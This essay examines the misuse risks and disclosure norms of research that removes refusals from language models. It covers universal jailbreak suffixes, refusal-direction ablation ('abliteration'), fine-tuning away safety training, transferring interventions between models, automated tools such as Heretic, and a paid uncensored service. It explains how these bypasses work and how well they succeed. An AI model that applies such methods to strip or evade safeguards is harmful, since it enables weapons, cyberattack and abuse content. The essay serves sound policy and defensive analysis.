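# Publishing methods that transfer the removal of AI refusals between models: misuse risks and disclosure norms

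## How refusals are removed, and what it means to transfer the removal

Large language models learn some things from their training text that could help a person do harm. Developers therefore add a later stage, refusal training, in which the model learns to decline requests that the developer judges harmful. Many users and researchers have looked for ways to undo this training, and the researchers have usually published what they found. Some recent papers describe how to find a change that weakens refusals in one model and transfer it to another. Whether publishing such methods makes misuse easier depends first on how models refuse and who can access their internal workings.

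### What refusal training leaves in place

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), in which OpenAI proposed a replacement for the usual refusal training, describes the older practice as teaching a model to comply fully with safe prompts and refuse unsafe ones outright. This training focuses on when to refuse, with little attention to what a harmful answer would contain. It works well on openly malicious requests but can fail when a user hides the purpose. OpenAI's alternative focuses on the safety of the answer instead of the request. Both methods train the model's behaviour and do not necessarily erase what it knows.

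Evidence suggests that training a finished model further, known as fine-tuning, mostly leaves its existing knowledge and capabilities in place. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning made small, localized changes inside a network and barely altered the model's capabilities. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared where models store simple facts, such as which country a city is in, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the locations before and after correlated at 0.98 or higher on every set of facts. This result is suggestive at best, because the study used small models and tested simple facts rather than dangerous knowledge such as weapons chemistry.

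Retraining tests more directly whether refusal training destroys knowledge, since destroyed knowledge would have to be taught again at length. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that further training undoes existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps, often fewer. They then trained models from scratch on text with dual-use biology material filtered out. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of training on the missing subject. One would expect a gap of that size if the usual safeguards hide knowledge that filtering stops a model from learning. The filtered models could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt.

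The ability to recognise a harmful request seems to survive as well. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent "this is harmful" and "I will refuse this" as distinct internal patterns. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studied three models that complied with nearly everything after harmful retraining. A simple classifier using the models' internal numbers could still separate 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 benign ones, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

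### Three ways round a refusal

What a person can do to a model depends on how much access the developer gives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, the numerical parameters that determine their output, anyone can download. Between these are chat applications and programming interfaces, some of which let customers fine-tune the model. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight. They are not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training code and data private. Users of an open-weight model have white-box access, which means they can inspect and alter its weights and internal activity, while customers of a hosted model see only its answers.

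A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make an unaltered model answer a request it would normally refuse. It requires only the ability to send text, so hosted models are exposed to it too. Hosted models are also the ones a developer can repair, by retraining them or filtering their inputs and outputs, and every user gets the fix at once. Bengio and colleagues write that many leading models now resist most of the familiar kinds of jailbreak, though people keep finding new ones.

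Further training can overwrite a model's tendency to refuse. This generally requires access to the weights, but a hosted model can also be vulnerable if its host offers fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training. The host can respond by screening customers' training data or closing the service. The paper observes that when the weights are public, removal is far cheaper and nobody can reverse it. It also cites work in which fine-tuning on benign data weakened a model's safety training, so some of this weakening is accidental.

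The remaining method is to change the model's internal numbers directly, either while it runs or permanently in the stored weights. This requires access to those numbers (white-box access), which ordinary customers of a hosted model don't have. To get it, an attacker would have to steal the weights, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

For an open-weight model, no fix for any of the three reaches every copy. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can stop further downloads from the usual sites but can't revoke copies people already have, and that those people can pass them on. Takedowns do deter casual users. A developer can also release an improved version, but nobody has to install it. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety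 Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest.

The outlook for the next model is uncertain. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three training methods to teach three models of eight or nine billion parameters to refuse. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected by developers with small edits. No method achieved all three.

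### Activations and directions

As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. In real models these lists have thousands of entries, but two entries are enough to show the idea.

Suppose that in model A the first number tracks how much a request concerns chemistry, and the second how strongly the model is heading towards a refusal. A chemistry question that the model is about to answer sits at (3, 0), and one that it is about to decline sits at (3, 4). The step from the first point to the second is (0, 4), so this toy model's refusal direction is straight up. Removing the upward part of every activation moves the declined question from (3, 4) to (3, 0). The model still represents it as a chemistry question, but now as one to answer.

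In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. A real refusal direction is a pattern spread over many numbers rather than confined to one.

Model B learned the same things in a separate training run, but its internal picture is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise from A's. The answered question sits at (0, 3) and the declined one at (−4, 3), so B's refusal direction points left. Copying A's refusal direction, "up", and cancelling it in B moves the declined question to (−4, 0). This removes the chemistry component and leaves the refusal component unchanged.

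Real networks behave much like this. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one small image network several times on the same handwritten digits. The distances between images stayed roughly the same across runs, while the coordinates changed. They also compared two well-known systems that turn English words into lists of numbers. For about 20,000 shared words, the average similarity between a word's two lists was 0.01, or effectively none. When they instead described each word by its angles to 300 reference words, the similarity rose to 0.86. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) joined half of one image network to half of another. This also failed with raw coordinates, and relative descriptions cut the error by a factor of 5 to 35.

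A map between the models translates a direction in one into the corresponding direction in the other. In the toy case, the map is a quarter turn anticlockwise, which takes A's "up" to B's "left". Researchers have long aligned the word spaces of different human languages this way, and *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) extended the method to separately trained networks. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) write in *PRISM* that because language models have different coordinates, a direction "cannot simply be copied between them". They learn their map by giving both models the same harmless inputs and matching up the activations.

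Intervention transfer means carrying a change over from one model to another in this way. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) calls the model where the change originates the donor and the other model the target, here called the recipient. A native intervention is a change worked out in the recipient itself, and it is the natural baseline for judging a transferred one.

Even a good map between two models may not be enough to transfer the removal of refusals. Du and colleagues compared base models with their own trained descendants, whose coordinates should be about as similar as those of any two models. The direction associated with truth transferred well, but the refusal direction differed. Moving it from the base model to the trained one had only limited effect, although moving it the other way worked. Nguyen and colleagues found that different training methods produce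 different refusal directions from the same starting model. So a transfer can fail because the map is poor, or because the recipient refuses in a different way from the donor and has no close equivalent of the donor's direction. Learning the map from harmless text can also be a problem, because if such text rarely moves the activations along the refusal direction, it provides little information about where the map should send that direction.

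Transfer does not let outsiders remove refusals from a closed model. Bonás and colleagues say that their procedure requires access to the recipient model during development. Anyone with that access could usually derive an intervention from the recipient itself, or retrain it, without a donor model. This is the main reason to doubt that transfer methods add much to misuse, though they could still matter if they greatly reduced the effort or skill required.

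### Judging a publication

Work on refusal directions is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction made models stop refusing, while adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. A developer who wants to understand why safety training breaks, or to strengthen it, needs much the same result as someone who wants to break it.

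The possibility that a finding could help a wrongdoer is a weak argument against publishing it. Marginal risk is a more useful measure. Kapoor and colleagues defined it for open models as the extent to which these models increase societal risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. For a paper, marginal risk is the misuse that publication adds beyond what existing methods and knowledge allow.

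Kapoor and colleagues assess the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add, in six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then establishes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst next presents evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could meet it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete. Their own 2024 ratings varied greatly by threat. They rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They rated it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could tune open image models to depict a particular person.

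The idea is more widely accepted than used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against such baselines. There is also a problem in principle because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, small increases in risk that are each acceptable alone can add up to a large one. The same objection applies to papers. Each published method becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every method in a long series could look nearly harmless. I don't think this makes the measure useless, but it means an author can't settle the question of risk by pointing to the previous paper.

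Six questions bring these considerations to bear on a particular publication:

1. **What access does the method need?** A method that works through text alone threatens hosted models, while one that needs white-box access is mostly a matter for open-weight models.
2. **What does it add?** For a transfer method the comparison is with native interventions and further training on the same recipient, since an unaltered model is too easy a baseline.
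3. **What did the authors release?** A description of an idea still leaves the reader with work to do. Working code leaves less, and an altered model ready to download leaves almost none.
4. **What did they withhold?** Holding back code or data only helps if a competent reader could not rebuild it quickly from the paper.
5. **Whom did they tell, and when?** The people with most reason to hear before publication are the developers of the affected models and the sites that host them.
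6. **Could anyone fix the flaw?** Advance warning buys time for a repair where a host controls the model. Where the weights are already public, it can help with later models and with defences outside the model, but the copies in circulation stay as they are.

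## The 2023 paper on jailbreak prompts that work across models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described the first widely known published bypass that transferred between models. It reported that an automated search on open-weight models could produce strings of characters that often made hosted chatbots answer harmful requests too.

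Researchers had known for years before the paper that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another. Zou and colleagues also cite a slightly earlier study in which roughly half of a small set of prompts made on GPT-2, an old open model, also worked on a later OpenAI model. The new strings, however, worked on the best-known chatbots of the day.

The authors had not set out to find prompts that work across models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had been attacking Meta's open chatbot when one of them, Zifan Wang, tried the attack on ChatGPT. To their surprise, it worked. They now knew of a flaw in other companies' products and had to decide whom to tell.

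### What the authors disclosed

Before publishing, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Metz (2023) reports in the *New York Times* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI heard about the paper, which came out on a Thursday, "earlier in the week". A few days is enough time to block a known string, but probably not to retrain a large model and check the result.

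Zou and colleagues released the paper, working code and their collection of harmful test requests, but they were more careful with examples. Their project page showed a fixed set of chatbot replies, chosen because the content was too vague or indirect to do much harm. In the paper, they cut detailed dangerous instructions from the replies they quoted. They also wrote that they avoided quoting full prompts, although an appendix prints at least one. Metz reproduces one of the published strings in an article and reports that they held back others to prevent widespread misuse.

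Withholding strings can't have achieved much once the code was public, since anyone able to run the code could make new ones. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and co-author, told Metz that there was no practical limit on how many such attacks a person could quickly produce. Withholding the code would have been a more serious restriction, because readers would have had to rebuild the search from the paper, which describes it in full.

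### The authors' reasons for publishing

In the paper's ethics statement, Zou and colleagues defend full disclosure. They argue that the techniques were simple and had appeared in similar forms before, so any dedicated team would have found them. They also argue that disclosure added little direct harm "for the time being", because people already shared handwritten jailbreaks widely. They expected the risk to grow as companies gave models more autonomy, and hoped that publication would make the danger clear and prompt research on defences.

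The claim about added harm is a marginal-risk argument, made before that term was common in debates about open models. It is convincing about one kind of user, someone who wanted a single forbidden answer from ChatGPT in the summer of 2023. That person could copy a handwritten jailbreak from the internet and had little need of a research paper.

The ethics statement's argument is less convincing from a company's side, because it compares the harmful content a user could get before and after publication but leaves out how publication makes the company's defenses less effective. On their project page, Zou and colleagues say that providers can often patch handwritten jailbreaks easily, but that it was unclear whether anyone could ever fully patch automated ones. Blocking a hundred known prompts gives a company some protection against people who copy them, but much less against a program that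 produces new ones on demand.

The claim that others would have found the method is also hard to judge. In one test against an open model, the paper's search succeeded 88% of the time, while the best earlier automatic method managed 25% and two others never succeeded. The paper's explanation for why such attacks did not already exist is that earlier researchers had concentrated on simpler problems, such as fooling programs that sort text into categories, and that models had only recently become capable enough to be worth attacking in this way. If so, the method was within easy reach, and someone else might well have published it soon afterwards. But finding it would still have taken expertise, and the released code let anyone download it.

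Publication could inform the many people outside the chatbot companies whose decisions depended on how well safety training worked. A confidential message to four companies would not have reached them. The Center for AI Safety, where some of the authors worked, told readers of its *AI Safety Newsletter #17* that decision makers should not assume that AI systems can be reliably protected from user attacks. It is less clear that these readers also needed the code, but other researchers did need it, or something like it, to check the result and test defences.

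### How the companies responded

The companies' first replies were polite and general. In statements to Metz, Anthropic said it was researching ways to block such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks, and Google said it would keep improving the guardrails in its chatbot, Bard.

The short notice did not lead to a fix by the day of publication, at least at OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported that he tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT and it worked as described. By August, according to Knight (2023) in *Wired*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each introduced blocks against the exploits in the paper, but none had found a way to stop such attacks in general. Kolter sent *Wired* some new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard,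 and said the team had thousands.

In a conference talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) still thought it worth attempting a live demonstration on ChatGPT. He chose GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 was harder to attack, and he joked that someone in the audience might be writing an update to stop him.

So advance warning helped the companies block the specific attacks in the paper but did little about the underlying weakness. They could block those attacks only because they ran the models themselves and could add filters or retrain. Zou and colleagues thought that Claude's chat page used such a filter on text before it reached the model, but that Anthropic's programming interface, which other software uses to reach Claude, did not.

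The researchers doubted that filters would hold for long. They note that in image recognition, attackers who faced a detector learned to fool it and the classifier together. The usual response is to use several defences at once. Communications of the ACM describes this as the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer has holes that other layers cover. An imperfect layer is still useful because it adds to an attacker's work, and a host can replace it if it fails.

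In coordinated disclosure, researchers warn those who can fix a flaw before they publish it. This could help Meta less than the other three companies, because people could download Meta's Llama 2 model. Meta could use the warning mainly for later models.

Jailbreaks remained a problem after the 2023 fixes. In May 2025 researchers at Ben Gurion University concluded that most chatbots were still easy to trick into giving harmful information, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Slashdot's *Most AI Chatbots Easily Tricked Into Giving Dangerous Responses, Study Finds*. This conclusion doesn't mean the 2023 strings still worked, and it is compatible with the growing resistance to familiar jailbreaks that Bengio and colleagues described.

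### Why the prompts transferred

The strings transferred much better to some models than to others. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests on which Zou and colleagues counted a success.

| Hosted model | Request alone | With one string | At least one of several strings worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
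| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The last column favors the attack because the attacker gets several tries at each request, but the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 is far too large to be explained by the counting method.

The authors suspected that their strings worked so well on GPT-3.5 because they had made them partly on Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers. Work on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its imitator than between unrelated models. If they were right, the strings' low success rate against Claude 2 is weaker evidence for its safety training than it seems, since nobody had tried strings made on an imitation of Claude 2. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 1 and PaLM 2 were also vulnerable. For those models, the authors suggest that training on similar text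 may be enough to produce some shared weaknesses.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak prompt is more likely to transfer to a second model if it works strongly on the first and the two models represent text in similar ways. They ran 10,329 known jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured similarity using only harmless prompts, by checking how often the same prompts were most alike in both models' representations.

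When two models were very similar, success on one always predicted success on the other well. When they were dissimilar, it sometimes predicted well and sometimes poorly. The relationship between similarity and transfer was more consistent among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In all three pairs they tried, the models became more alike and prompts made on the imitator worked better on the original. This is good evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, at least among open models of these sizes. They did not test this method on a closed commercial model.

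Their measure of similarity ignores rotation, so it would count the toy models A and B in the previous section, whose internal pictures differed by a quarter turn, as identical. Yet a refusal direction copied from A did nothing useful in B. A prompt avoids that problem because it is text, which each model converts into its own activations. Nobody has to learn a map between the models or see inside the recipient.

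Angell and colleagues describe transfer as inconsistent and sometimes elusive, especially against models with heavy safety training. They also warn that weak automated judges often count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful, which makes transfer look more common than it is. This also makes success rates from different papers hard to compare.

### Open models that resemble closed ones

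These results mean that a company selling access to a closed model takes a risk if it releases a closely related open one. Outsiders can use the open model to look for prompts that will work on the closed one, without sending the company suspicious requests that it might notice. In 2023, Bruce Schneier singled this out in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* as the most important part of the original paper. But the company holds both sets of weights, so before release it could measure how similar the models are and check whether prompts that defeat the open one also defeat the closed one.

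Keeping the related model private would not remove the risk. Angell and colleagues made models from different companies more alike using only harmless answers, which a hosted model gives to every customer. They recommend putting more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. A host can audit and upgrade these safeguards without changing the model.

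The same findings make it harder to decide whom to warn. In 2023, the researchers had a short list of companies with known products. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied firms that privately fine-tune a public model for their own services, and found that prompts made on the public model transfer best to these fine-tuned versions. Researchers can warn the developer of the public model, but they can't list everyone who has built on it, and some of the affected products may not exist yet.

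Tan and colleagues published a defence in the same paper as their attack, and report that it reduces this kind of transfer while keeping the model useful. The 2023 team had given named companies a few days' warning but no defence. A published defence can reach firms the researchers don't know about, including those that adopt the public model later, but it gives no firm a head start on an attacker who reads the paper the same day.

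## The 2024 refusal-direction paper and the tools that followed

The companies in the 2023 case could block a published string because they ran the chatbots themselves. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues published a method for removing the refusal direction from open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. A user needs only a copy of the weights. Within about two years, people had built automated software based on the idea, uploaded thousands of altered models, and started a company that sells access to one.

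### What the paper found

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction whose removal made the model far more likely to answer a set of 100 harmful instructions. They also showed that removing the direction each time the model runs is mathematically equivalent to editing it out of the stored weights once.

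The permanent edit matters more for misuse because it produces an ordinary model file, which one person can make and any number of people can download and use without knowledge of model internals. The 2024 paper openly describes the technique as "a simple yet effective white-box jailbreak method".

They compared it with other jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set whose own classifier scores the answers. The table gives the success rate, in percent, for four of the models. The first and last columns of figures show results with "standing instructions", the text that a developer places before every conversation.

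| Model | Unaltered | Edited, with standing instructions | Edited, without them | Unaltered, with a separate string for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not tested |

The strings in the last column come from the search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, which had to be run separately for each request. On Qwen 7B, a single edit to the weights worked about as well as those searches. On Llama 2, the edit looks weak unless the system prompt is removed. People who run the model on their own computers can leave out the system prompt, so the results without it are a better guide to the risk.

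The edit did little damage to the models' abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a fourth test, TruthfulQA, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse, so some change is unsurprising. The researchers used several measures of a chat model's coherence because they considered each one flawed in some way.

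They also found a connection with the 2023 strings. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, harmful requests normally produced strong activity along the refusal direction. Adding a string that worked as a jailbreak reduced this activity to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length made little difference. So a string in the prompt can disable the same mechanism as an edit to the model's internals. They tested only one string on this one model and did not claim that the result explains such attacks in general.

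Later researchers have found the "single direction" account too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model couldn't do or questions too vague to answer. Strengthening or weakening any of the directions had much the same effect on behaviour, but removing one left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reviews earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that control refusal.

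This changes the theory more than the risk of misuse. Arditi and colleagues presented their paper as proof that such a direction exists and said their method of finding it was probably not the best. Others have since improved the method, and in recent tests automated tools removed nearly all refusals.

### The argument from fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues based their ethics section on a comparison with fine-tuning, which researchers already knew could undo refusal training. They wrote that their own method cost under $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. They also called it simpler, because it needed no further training and no harmful answers for the model to imitate. They accepted that this "marginally lowers the bar" but believed that it "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models".

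"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also argues that publishing was useful because policymakers and researchers needed to agree on how fragile existing safeguards were, and a cheap, simple bypass was good evidence. It says the risk from the models of 2024 might be fairly low but could soon become significant as models improved.

The section doesn't mention any warning to the developers of the 13 models. Such a warning could have helped only with later releases. Much of the idea was already public. Two of the authors had posted early experiments on Llama 2 in 2023, and the paper cites several groups that had found internal patterns linked to refusals or to harmful requests.

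The comparison with fine-tuning holds up well on price. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 CTC Sentinel article on a pilot study by the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, cites two earlier results. In one, ten harmful examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning removed the safety behaviour of a commercial hosted model. In the other, less than $200 of fine-tuning on a single graphics card cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. The difference between $5 and $200 would hardly have deterred someone determined to misuse a model in 2024. Having to find or write harmful answers may have deterred more people than the price did, and the new method removed that requirement.

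However, the ethics section considers only what one person must spend to strip the refusals from one model, and leaves out copying. A person who downloads a stripped model spends nothing, whichever method its maker used. Someone would probably have fine-tuned the refusals out of the most popular models anyway. A cheaper method makes more difference to the less popular models, which nobody would otherwise have stripped, and to how soon after a release the stripped version appears. According to an alert by the law firm Akerman, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a removal tool, told the *Financial Times* that he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

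### From paper to program

People who altered models this way came to call it abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". At first it took some skill, because users had to understand the method, apply it to a particular model and judge whether it had worked. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now do it (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News, May 2026).

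The difference is software such as Weidmann's Heretic, which automates the whole process and can finish in a few minutes, WXXI News reports. Heretic rose in popularity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in February 2026, according to Alice's research. Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, a paper published by Alice, cites a 2025 study that compared four such programs.

Orr also measured what a user with no expertise can get from the tool. He ran Heretic on five models from five developers, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and gave each model 110 plainly harmful requests before and after the alteration. The models complied with 5.8% of the requests before and 98.0% after. How well a model had refused at the start made no difference, and the one that had refused every request complied with all of them afterward. Altering these five models and a sixth took less than an hour in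 total on one consumer machine.

Alice sells safety testing and protection to AI developers, so it gains when the problem looks serious, which is a reason to read its figures with care. They do agree with an independent pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, which included two stripped models. CTC Sentinel gives those models' compliance rates as 89% and 100%. Orr himself gives a more important caveat, which is that he measured whether a model tried to give the requester what they wanted, not whether its answers were correct or would work. A model of this size may give wrong instructions for a chemical weapon, and his test would count that as a success.

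Orr's sixth model was a version of Llama 3.1 that other people had already fine-tuned to remove its safety restrictions. It still refused 43% of the requests, and abliteration reduced that to 3%. The fine-tuning in the $200 experiment left a refusal rate of about 1%, so this one model doesn't show that abliteration is generally more thorough than fine-tuning. The results of fine-tuning probably vary a great deal with the skill and aims of whoever does it. An automated tool lets a beginner get a result that previously took some skill.

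Arditi and colleagues defended publication in 2024 by pointing to fine-tuning as an existing technique. Orr defends his paper in a similar way, writing that abliteration, the technique they published, is already known and widely used and that he contributes only measurement. Each defense is reasonable on its own, but together they illustrate the problem with marginal risk raised in the first section, that each publication raises the baseline for judging the next.

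### Counting the altered models

Most estimates of how far abliteration has spread come from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The available counts do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Number on Hugging Face | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 600 | abliterated models | WXXI News |
| March 2026 | over 4,800 | models with the tag "abliterated" | Orr |
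| May 2026 | over 6,000 | abliterated models | WXXI News |
| July 2026 | over 6,500 | models with the tag "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Stokel-Walker |

The last figure comes from Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article of 11 November in the newsletter *Transformer*. It includes two tags that the other figures don't, "uncensored", which can describe a model whose maker fine-tuned it without altering a refusal direction, and "heretic", which refers to Weidmann's tool. Despite the extra tags, the July total is only slightly higher than the May total. Growth may have slowed, or the two counts may have used different search methods. The rise from about 600 to over 6,000 is too large for differences in tags or search methods to explain, but the May and July figures can't show a trend.

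The totals also overstate the number of distinct models, because many entries are variants or compressed copies of one another. Orr found one account with 187 compressed versions and another with 54 abliterated variants. He put total downloads of models tagged "abliterated" at over 3.5 million, including 398,000 for the most popular model. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because one person may download several versions, and nobody knows how many of the files anyone ran.

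A security specialist who searched Hugging Face for malicious software examined 3.27 million public repositories, according to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The 6,500 altered models equal about 0.2% of that total, so abliteration is still a minority interest among people who modify models. The small share is little comfort, though, because a single good model with its refusals removed can serve everyone who wants one.

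Stokel-Walker found several models on Hugging Face that their makers openly market for offensive cyber operations. One model's creators say they tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed for attacks, and the company removed one such model in early October 2026. It did not answer when he asked why it had removed that one and left others.

### A paid service

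The strongest open models are too big to run on a home computer. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 27 July 2026. An article in CTC Sentinel called its size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". It warned that the barrier would disappear as soon as someone with enough hardware ran a version with the refusals removed and sold access to it.

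By early September, Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, was offering a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released the original model the month before. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the startup advertises its version for offensive cyber work, testing AI agents and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) adds that the company runs the model itself and charges for access, and doesn't offer the altered weights for download.

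The company says it used orthogonalization, the term Arditi and colleagues gave to their permanent edit in the 2024 paper. It also says that it altered GLM-5.3 itself and that the model's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". The company has a commercial interest in these claims. CTC Sentinel describes abliteration of the largest models as uncertain and often harmful to performance, although someone had already demonstrated it on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

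Removing GLM-5.3's refusals matters because the model can write working exploits. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found it could do so for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once Anthropic had removed its safety restrictions. The 2024 refusal-direction paper warned that the risk would grow as models became more capable, and people can now apply its method to far stronger models.

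Unlike a model file on Hugging Face, a hosted service can be misused by people without suitable hardware, because they can reach it through a web browser. But its operator can watch for abuse, refuse some requests and close accounts, which is impossible once a person has the weights. Abliteration.ai uses some of these controls. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that the company was also working on preventing violence and let customers add their own filters, but did not yet have robust identity checks.

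So the service helps people most if they want a strong model, lack the equipment to run one and don't mind a company seeing their requests. That describes many security testers and some careless criminals. More cautious criminals would prefer to run a weaker model on a private machine. Gizmodo quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who was more alarmed that an American company could sell such access "without any regulation".

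### Evidence of harm

The tests and counts so far show that models with their refusals removed are easy to get and will answer almost anything. There is little evidence that anyone has come to harm because of one.

In late April 2026 NCITE, a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports, hosted a demonstration of abliterated models for members of the US House of Representatives. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards, in a video that WXXI News quotes, that he was frightened by how readily available the software was on "kind of the black market", and that people could use it to destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction. The models and tools are on ordinary public websites, which makes them easier to find than he suggested. But a demonstration can only show legislators what answers an abliterated model gives, not how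 often people act on those answers or whether they would have worked.

Forum posts offer evidence closer to real use. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, an anonymous member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. According to the security vendor Alice, a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. WXXI News reports both cases, along with several X accounts whose owners said they had used abliterated models to produce pornography.

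These cases show interest and, in the first, probable intent, but they don't show that an altered model helped. The ISIS supporter may have been boasting, and an "uncensored" model isn't necessarily abliterated. The scammer received a recommendation, but the report doesn't indicate whether he followed it. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes a wider pattern of criminals turning increasingly to uncensored models, but also to models that other criminals have built for the purpose and to jailbreaks of mainstream models. Abliteration is therefore one option among several.

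The most serious cases on record are not known to involve altered models. Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 tools. CTC Sentinel does not say that any of those tools had its refusals removed. The pilot study suggests why a plotter might not need to remove them. Only two of the 27 models it covered had been stripped of refusals, and the rest had their normal safeguards, yet about a third of all answers gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. When testers claimed to be researchers instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42% with no other trick.

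If a plotter can get an answer 42% of the time by giving a false excuse, abliteration helps them less than the jump from 5.8% to 98% suggests. It still helps, because they no longer have to think of an excuse or try again, and no company sees their requests.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of safety. People run these models offline on their own computers, so nobody else has a record of what they ask. An investigator would normally learn of misuse from a seized machine or a confession. Court cases also reach the public months or years after the events, as CTC Sentinel points out, and the easy tools are recent. If abliterated models had contributed to a crime in the spring of 2026, it might well have still been unreported by the autumn.

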